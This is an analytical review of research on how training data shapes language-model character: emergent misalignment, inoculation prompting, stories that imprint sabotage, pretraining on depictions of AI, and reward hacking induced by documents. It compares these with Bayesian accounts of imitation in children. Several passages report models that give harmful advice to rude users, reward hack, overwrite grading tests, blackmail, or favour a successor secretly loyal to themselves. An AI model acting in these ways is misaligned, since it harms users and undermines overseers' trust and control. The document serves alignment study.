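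### Understanding the marker

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" looks like the first training prompt but means the opposite. A model that had understood the role-play instruction should have responded differently to the two prompts, but several copies took on the character under both. For those copies, the instruction seems to have become a cue for the character, regardless of the instruction's meaning.

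Three-year-olds did better on a comparable problem, distinguishing an adult who was pretending to write from one who was trying to write with a dry pen. They too relied on cues, such as the adult's playful or puzzled manner, but they could use them to tell apart two actions with the same visible result, whereas the models failed to tell apart two similar sentences with opposite meanings. The results from the second prompt don't show whether a better description would produce something closer to understanding, because a narrower trigger could also be just a more specific cue.

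### Stories that the user asked for

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories that the assistant writes at a user's request. This is a step further removed from the assistant than role-play, because it writes about other people instead of speaking as one of them. In each story, one person asks another for help with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories, the person asking starts to insult the helper, who stays friendly but begins giving subtly harmful advice.

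The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on new subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, but never when the user remained polite. In one example, it first warned a user to be careful with a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after an insult. A model trained only on stories without sabotage gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

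Models also picked up preferences that no character expressed aloud. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at dislike, such as by describing fingers that pause over the keys. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time. The rate was 66% when the narration suggested that the helper enjoyed spreadsheets, and 43% when it suggested neither. Copying phrases does not easily explain these results, since the stories never state a preference.

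*Story Imprinting* points out that these results are hard to explain with the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. A decent assistant can write a story about a vindictive person when asked, so under that account, training on such a story should do little to strengthen a vindictive character.

The user's request explains only why the assistant wrote a story. The user never mentioned sabotage, so the helper's revenge is as unrequested as the flaws in the original insecure code. If the user had asked for a story about a helper who takes revenge, the revenge would have been less surprising, and the model might have generalized less from it. Comparing these two requests would be the closest equivalent of the teaching control for fiction.

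Models seem to separate characters by how much they resemble the assistant, rather than by whether they are fictional. In one experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was trained on stories about two kinds of helper. When told not to do something, the polite helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second dataset swapped the two topics. In later conversations, the model showed the polite helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10%. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had therefore learned both habits, and which one appeared depended on the character it was playing.

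Changing one detail about a helper could also increase the helper's influence on the model. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, which appeared on mugs and sweatshirts, and filled it in afterward. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from universities like Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones. Nobody had trained it to identify with either group. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters influenced the assistant no more than stories about humans.

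These datasets contain little besides the stories, whereas developers train real models on many kinds of text. Simple habits persisted when the researchers added ordinary conversations. But in a base model, similar characters had much less influence when the mixture was closer to normal training text.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Before a model is trained as an assistant, it is pretrained on a vast body of text that includes many descriptions of AI from science fiction, news and research papers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect a model's behavior. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the text about AI in the training data. They removed most of this text from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total data, about AI systems facing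 high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the rate on the covered questions after training as an assistant, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

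| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | Other questions | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect that remained after assistant training and extended to situations the documents did not cover. The effect of documents about bad behaviour is less clear. After assistant training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on an ordinary amount of text about AI. When the researchers added documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, the rate after assistant training was 42% to 43%. They trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of what a model would do.

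Tice and colleagues report that training models on text about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on bad examples. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found a similar result. Two of its three models had been pretrained for good behaviour, but harmful fine-tuning left all three about equally misaligned, and an inoculation prompt helped them equally. Descriptions of AI may therefore change what a model does by default without changing what it learns from a demonstrator.

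Training a model on descriptions of a specific habit can also affect that habit, even without demonstrations. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, the other said it never reward hacks, and neither contained an example of a hack. In the largest model, hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. One smaller model did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second.

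Realistic assistant training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. But the documents could still affect a model's behavior later. After assistant training in a further experiment, models reasoned very little about how to maximize reward. When Hu and colleagues then rewarded hacking, such reasoning became much more common in models that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude.

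### Fiction about well-behaved machines

Most of this text describes AI behaviour as fact. Tice and colleagues found that stories worked much worse than their other documents, but this is weak evidence that the models recognized fiction and discounted it. The researchers tried about 5,000 rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being named by a special token. Many of the words in these stories described plot and scenery, and the stories rarely involved situations like those in the test. The 6.9-billion-parameter models may also have been too small to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes choices.

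Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on clearly fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They tested whether the models would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Adding about 12,000 stories to other documents about the constitution and good AI conduct cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about situations like those in the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger collection of documents and stories.

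Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction led the models to associate AI with bad behaviour. On their account, a model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues the story. They found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. This shows that some of its good behaviour depends on the name Claude, but it does not show where the bad behaviour came from.

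Stories can also describe why a character acts, which may be part of their advantage. The researchers tested more directly whether reasons help, using transcripts in which the assistant resists a temptation to misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the explanations probably made that behaviour generalize further, though the responses may also have been better in other ways.

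### False claims presented as fact

Training text can also present something false as fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models accept false claims by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about each claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. For most kinds of claim, it kept affirming the claim even when told, "You were just finetuned on something false." It was more likely to abandon claims that contradicted basic science.

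A model given a claim only in its system prompt also used it, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it. Models can therefore go along with a claim for the length of a conversation without adopting it. Training had a more lasting effect. *Story Imprinting* reports that Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of the people associated with a claim had little effect on whether models came to believe it.

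A label saying that a document is false is a stronger warning than an unreliable source. But if the surprise explanation is right, even that label would do little, because it doesn't reveal which false claim the document contains. The figure of 450°F would be almost as unexpected as before, and the model would still have to learn it. A label that also stated the claim should leave the model less to learn.

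## Inverse planning as a model of both kinds of learner

Explaining away predicts that a learner should conclude less from an action that circumstances account for, but not how much less. Inverse planning can quantify this by working back from an observed action to the goals, beliefs and costs that would make it a sensible choice. Cognitive scientists have written it as a Bayesian model, in which the learner weighs each possible reason by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the action.

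### The formula

For an action A, a situation S and a possible reason R, the model is

P(R | A, S) ∝ P(A | R, S) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, which is how likely the learner thought reason R was before seeing the action. P(A | R, S) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that reason would take action A in situation S. P(R | A, S) is the posterior, which is how likely the learner thinks the reason is after seeing the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each reason under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

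To find the likelihood, the learner imagines the demonstrator making a plan. The model assumes that the demonstrator chooses among the available actions with probability

P(A | R, S) ∝ exp(β × U(A, R, S))

U is the action's utility, which is what the demonstrator would gain from it, given the reason, minus what they would lose by taking it in that situation. β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The choice is random when β is 0 and almost always the best action when β is high.

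Suppose an adult with free hands can light a lamp with her hand or her forehead, and using her forehead takes 3.9 units more effort. With β at 1, she would use her forehead only 2% of the time if it had no advantage, and 90% of the time if it had an advantage worth 6.1 units. An infant who began with a belief of 0.1 that the head matters should then reach

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.83

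An adult clutching a blanket would have to let go of it to use her hand, so she would probably use her head whether or not it matters. If the likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.9, the posterior is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.10

which is almost exactly where the infant started. Explaining away follows from the formula and needs no rule of its own.

The result depends on these numbers, which nobody has measured in infants. An infant who thought the adult careless, with β at 0.5, would reach only 0.40 after seeing her free hands. "The head matters" has to mean something like the head being part of the proper way to use this lamp. It cannot mean that the lamp lights only for a head, because infants who have just lit it by hand go on to use their heads.

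### Adults watching a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the model on adults. They showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused each animation to ask how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to, but when it took the same path around a solid wall, they still found that goal plausible. As with the father's elbow and the tray, people interpreted the same movement differently because the situation differed.

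The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a rule of thumb, that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, after correcting for the more complex models' flexibility. Sixteen people took part in each experiment.

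| Model | Judging as the dot moves | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Inverse planning with changeable goals did best, but the rule of thumb came close because the latest move reveals the goal in most animations. In the first experiment, inverse planning did better mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous and an earlier detour was informative. Between experiments, the model's best value for β fell from 2.0 to 0.5, and its best value for the chance of a goal change at each step rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest sensible reasons for these shifts, such as the harder task, but they did not predict the values in advance.

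In a maze, an observer only has to infer which of a few goals someone is pursuing, but the reasons that matter for insecure code include what sort of person would write it. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2016) extends inverse planning to judgments about people. It proposes that even young children assume people choose whatever brings the most reward relative to its cost. With this assumption, a child can work out from people's choices what they know and want, and also who is competent, who deserves blame and who is a friend.

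### Many goals behind one action

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to infer a person's or animal's goals from a record of its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most from given rewards, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

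Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person does. Ng and Russell therefore began by describing the whole set of rewards under which a given behaviour is best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions later methods that build on theirs, including a Bayesian one that uses a prior to help choose among the candidate rewards.

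Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about the best behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. They prove that if an agent's choices include some randomness, an observer can recover the reward by seeing how the agent behaves under that same reward in sufficiently different environments.

An infant watches an adult light a lamp three times with her head, though her hands are free. The adult may think the lamp works better that way, be following a custom, or simply enjoy it. A fourth head touch would not help the infant tell which, because the infant would still have seen her in only one environment. Watching her with a different lamp, or alone in a room, might help. The same reasoning may explain why a few clean examples help so much in inoculation prompting, since they show the assistant in a second environment.

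### The insecure code in numbers

To apply the formula to insecure code, let the reason be the assistant's character. Suppose the learner starts with a belief of 0.01 that the assistant is harmful. When a user asks for ordinary help, a harmful assistant might plant a flaw 80% of the time and a decent one 0.1% of the time. After one flawed reply, the belief becomes

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.89

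If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant might supply it 90% of the time. The likelihoods are equal, so the belief stays at 0.01.

The formula also connects this account with the surprise explanation of inoculation, which holds that a training prompt works by making the response more predictable. A Bayesian learner who fully expected a reply learns almost nothing from it about anyone's character. This is because a likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the posterior cannot exceed the prior divided by the overall probability of the action. A requested flaw has an overall probability of 0.9, so the belief in a harmful character cannot rise above 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, however likely a harmful assistant is to produce the flaw.

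The reverse does not hold. It is surprising when an assistant signs off in Latin for no reason, but if harmful and decent assistants are equally unlikely to do so, the belief does not change. The two explanations therefore differ only when a reply is unexpected.

This matters for the proposal to compare a teacher's request for flawed code with a thief's, because inverse planning predicts hardly any difference between them if both requests make the code very likely. For the predictions to differ much, the requests would have to leave the code improbable. Suppose a thief's request gets flawed code from a harmful assistant 80% of the time and from a decent one 0.2% of the time, while a strangely worded request from a teacher gets it from either kind 1% of the time. The code is then about equally surprising in both cases, but seeing it should put the probability that the assistant is harmful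 at 0.80 after the thief's request and 0.01 after the teacher's.

A demonstrator's reasons also include their beliefs. A wrong answer is evidence of dishonesty only if the person giving it knows better, since an honest but ignorant person would give it too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned. It builds on the finding that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more inclined to evil, even though the errors are harmless. Inverse planning would predict this if the model recognizes the errors. But an answer that contradicts a model's beliefs is also surprising, so the result does not favour inverse planning over an explanation based on surprise.

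### Which steps children copy

Buchsbaum and colleagues applied a Bayesian model to what children do, whereas the people watching a maze only had to say what they thought. The researchers gave 81 children, aged about four and a half on average, a toy that played music. An adult said she did not know how it worked and tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. Depending on the child's group, the sequences that produced music had all three actions in common, only the last two, or only the last one. The child then had a turn with the toy.

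In a second experiment, 27 new children saw the sequences in which the last two actions mattered, but this time the adult said she knew the toy and would show them how it worked. The table shows how many children in each group performed a whole successful sequence, only its last two actions, only its last action, or something else.

| What the successful sequences shared | Whole sequence | Last two | Last one | Something else |
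|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The last two actions | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The last action | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| The last two actions, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children performed only the last two actions, a pair they had never seen performed by itself. They must have compared the sequences instead of copying one of them. No child did this when the adult was a teacher.

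In the model, the child considers every set of sequences that might cause the music and rules out those that conflict with what she saw. Her prior has two adjustable settings, one favouring explanations with few causes and the other favouring longer sequences, on the assumption that adults seldom waste effort. Buchsbaum and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the first experiment, where the model's predictions correlated with children's behaviour at 0.93.

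For the second experiment, they added an assumption about teachers:

P(demonstration | cause) ∝ P(cause | demonstration)

The left side is the probability that a teacher will choose a demonstration, given the true cause of the music. The right side is how strongly a learner would believe in that cause after seeing the demonstration. This is still inverse planning, but the teacher's goal is for the child to know how the toy works. A useless squeeze would mislead the child, so a teacher has reason to leave it out, while someone who only wants to hear music might include it without thinking. The same three actions are therefore better evidence that all three are necessary when the adult is teaching than when she is only trying to make the toy play music.

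The predictions correlated with children's behaviour at 0.99, with the settings unchanged from the first experiment. This is a more demanding test than refitting the settings for each experiment, as Baker and colleagues did. But the correlation is based on only a handful of proportions, and nearly half of the taught children did something else, apparently a mixture of exploration and mistakes. The researchers also compared the taught children with a group from the earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning children to the two groups.

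Bonawitz and colleagues used the same assumption about teachers to explain why a lesson about a squeaker discourages children from looking for a toy's other functions. Suppose a child thinks a toy is as likely to have one function as several. If the toy only squeaks, a helpful teacher will always show only the squeak. If it does more, she might show only the squeak one time in ten. After the lesson, the child should think the probability that the toy has no other functions is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An adult would set off the squeaker by accident about equally often with either toy, so seeing such an accident should leave the child's estimate near 0.5.

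Other species may not combine evidence in this way. In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues gave 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys a task in which two actions came before a reward. They concluded that only the children combined social and physical information when deciding what to copy.

### Infants and robots

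Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007), in *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, set out a model that does not assume efficiency. They describe imitation as developing in four stages: random movement, copying of body movements, copying of actions on objects, and copying of what someone was trying to do. Random movement gives the infant a forward model, an estimate of what each action will bring about. Together with experience of how people pursue particular goals, it lets her infer a goal from what she sees:

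P(goal | state, action, next state) ∝ P(next state | state, action) × P(action | state, goal) × P(state | goal) × P(goal)

The second term on the right corresponds to the likelihood in inverse planning. Baker and colleagues calculate it from costs, whereas Rao and colleagues' learner counts how often each action has accompanied each goal. This learner can recognize the goal of someone who habitually acts inefficiently, but it has little evidence about the goal of a new action, such as a head touch.

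Rao and colleagues tested the model in a simulated maze with three possible goals. After watching one or two routes to each goal, the program identified the demonstrator's goal soon after the start of a new route. No infants took part, so the result shows that the method can work but not that infants use it. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) later developed the method for robots.

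The model also assumes that the demonstrator and the learner expect the same effects from each action. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can lead to wrong inferences. This may have happened in the lamp experiment with the buttoned blanket, where infants who misread the scene would have reasoned correctly from a false premise.

### Fine-tuning as an update over characters

A language model in training does not multiply priors by likelihoods. There is a simple case, though, in which the training arithmetic would do nearly the same thing. Imagine a model that stores a list of characters, gives each character c a share w, and predicts a reply by averaging what the characters would write:

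P(reply | prompt) = Σ w(c) × P(reply | prompt, c)

Suppose that training can change only the shares, and that each share is proportional to exp(z(c)), where z(c) is an adjustable number. One small training step on a reply then changes z(c) in proportion to

P(c | reply, prompt) − w(c)

This is the Bayesian posterior for that character minus its prior. For the harmful character, the difference is 0.89 − 0.01 = 0.88 when the flaw is unrequested and zero when it is requested. Such a model would move towards the Bayesian answer without calculating it.

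Real models have no such list, and training can change all of their weights. It can therefore also change what a character does, for example by teaching the decent assistant to write flawed code without changing its other behavior. Fine-tuning resembles a Bayesian update more closely the more it selects a character rather than altering one.

Marks and colleagues believe that selection is a large part of it. They compare inoculation to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act, rather than learning to bully as a child praised for real bullying would. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that models can "infer" properties of the process that produced their training data. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is often too coherent and persistent to come from isolated errors, so fine-tuning must shift a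 general disposition.

The form of the training text matters in a way that fits this view. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents and found that those that most strongly activate the features behind misalignment were stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses made from the same content did. Unlike a web page about a villain, which is evidence about the villain, a villainous response to a user is evidence about the assistant. However, the tests also consist of instructions and responses, so resemblance between training and test could produce the same result.

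Nadaf tested a more distinctive prediction. If a model treats bad advice as evidence about the adviser, the same amount of bad advice should be stronger evidence when it covers four subjects than when it covers one. Training on four subjects together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained updates did. But the extra effect was only about a tenth of the total, and it reversed on a measure that also accounted for how probable good answers had become. A judge rated 26.9% of the model's written answers as misaligned after training on four subjects and an average of 15.4% after training on one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .15).

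Two of Nadaf's other measurements count against a clean update. A strong version of the inference account predicts that a model can revise its picture of the author while barely worsening its other predictions, but Nadaf found that the loss curved upwards about seven times as sharply along the directions associated with persona as along random ones. Relative to the size of the step, a first training step on harmless chat also pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. Harmless chat would push the imaginary model with its list of characters away from misaligned answers.

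The amount of data is another difficulty. With the numbers above, two unrequested flaws would raise the belief in a harmful character above 0.999, yet GPT-4o trained on 6,000 and gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the standard questions. One could reply that the examples are not independent, since 6,000 flaws by one author with a single bad habit give a learner little more information than a few dozen. The learner might also consider that the author may be careless with code but otherwise decent. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the predictions much vaguer.

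The order of the examples should not matter to a Bayesian learner of this kind, because multiplying likelihoods gives the same result in any order. In fine-tuning, order matters a great deal. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o still misbehaved under the Python prompt after training on insecure code mixed with four times as many helpful conversations. Training on the insecure code first and helpful conversations afterwards almost eliminated the misbehavior. The amounts of data also differed, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

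If fine-tuning selects a character, it should also leave the model's characters intact, whereas *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning damages them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the account of Marks and colleagues does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

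Fine-tuning therefore seems to resemble a Bayesian update more in direction than in size. Changing the request usually changes the spread of misbehaviour as the formula predicts, but the formula poorly predicts how much evidence a model needs or how it combines good and bad examples.

### Repairing the mispredictions

A researcher can make the formula fit almost any single result by changing one of its numbers. In the experiment where an adult with free hands lit the lamp twice with her head and twice by hand, hardly any infants then copied the head touch. Yet with the likelihoods used above, an infant should still believe with a probability of 0.70 that the head matters. If someone who thinks the head matters would use it 99% of the time instead of 90%, that probability drops to 0.03, while the probability after a single head touch only rises from 0.83 to 0.85. The new value is plausible,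 but it is just an excuse for the failed prediction unless the researcher keeps it for the next experiment, as Buchsbaum and colleagues kept theirs.

The infants who had grown used to the blanket are harder to explain, because they copied the adult as often as if her hands had been free, although under the formula they have almost no reason to. Perhaps they thought she could have let go of the blanket. But for the head touch to raise their belief even to 0.5, they would have to be about 91% sure of this, after five minutes of watching her manage without her hands. Researchers could check by rolling a ball towards her and seeing whether infants expect her to reach for it. Without a separate test like this, the explanation brings back the old problem with rational imitation, that either result would support it. Another option is to add to the model a chance that the blanket distracts infants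 from the head touch. Researchers can test this by tracking infants' eyes, but if distraction explains the whole pattern, the inference about her hands is unnecessary.

Children who copy steps they consider silly also contradict the formula if physical effects are the only reasons it allows for a step. The usual fix is to give the step a social value, such as doing things properly or being like the adult. Buchsbaum and colleagues similarly suggest that children may think repeated actions with no visible result have a social purpose, but they did not test this. Without further constraints, a social value could explain any action. It becomes testable if it must also show up in other behavior, as it did when children protested at the puppet that left a step out. That experiment could not settle whether a stronger norm also leads to more copying, because copying was already so common. A cleaner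 test would make the useless step increasingly tiring. If children weigh a fixed social value against effort, copying should decline along the curve that β predicts.

Some models that had learned a character under an instruction to adopt an unexpected one also adopted that character when told never to adopt an unexpected one. An instruction that forbids a role should make the role improbable for any assistant, so the formula predicts the opposite result. The formula can still fit if S stands for the model's internal representation of the prompt, because the two instructions may be represented in similar ways. Researchers could refute this version as long as they measure that similarity before they test the behaviour. But a model that had merely tied the character to a certain internal state, without representing any reason, would behave in the same way, so changing S in this way means giving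 up the claim that the model understood the instruction.

Single words raise a similar problem, as when a prompt about hating owls kept a model from becoming fond of them. The formula can explain this if the hidden cause is simply having owls in mind. If so, a prompt that mentions an owl only in passing should also protect the model, which can be tested. Marks and colleagues have a more general defence for some other oddities, such as meaningless strings that make a model accept harmful requests. They attribute these to faults in the underlying model, which garbles the character it is playing. They may be right, but unless someone can say beforehand which words will trigger a fault, the same defence could explain any failure.

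With language models, researchers can measure part of what they have to guess in infants, because they can calculate how probable a training response is under each prompt before training. If the word "malicious" makes insecure code much more probable than "evil" does, the formula can explain why "malicious" protects better. If the two words make the code equally probable, the formula would need some other difference between them, and anyone who proposes one should first have to find it in the model.
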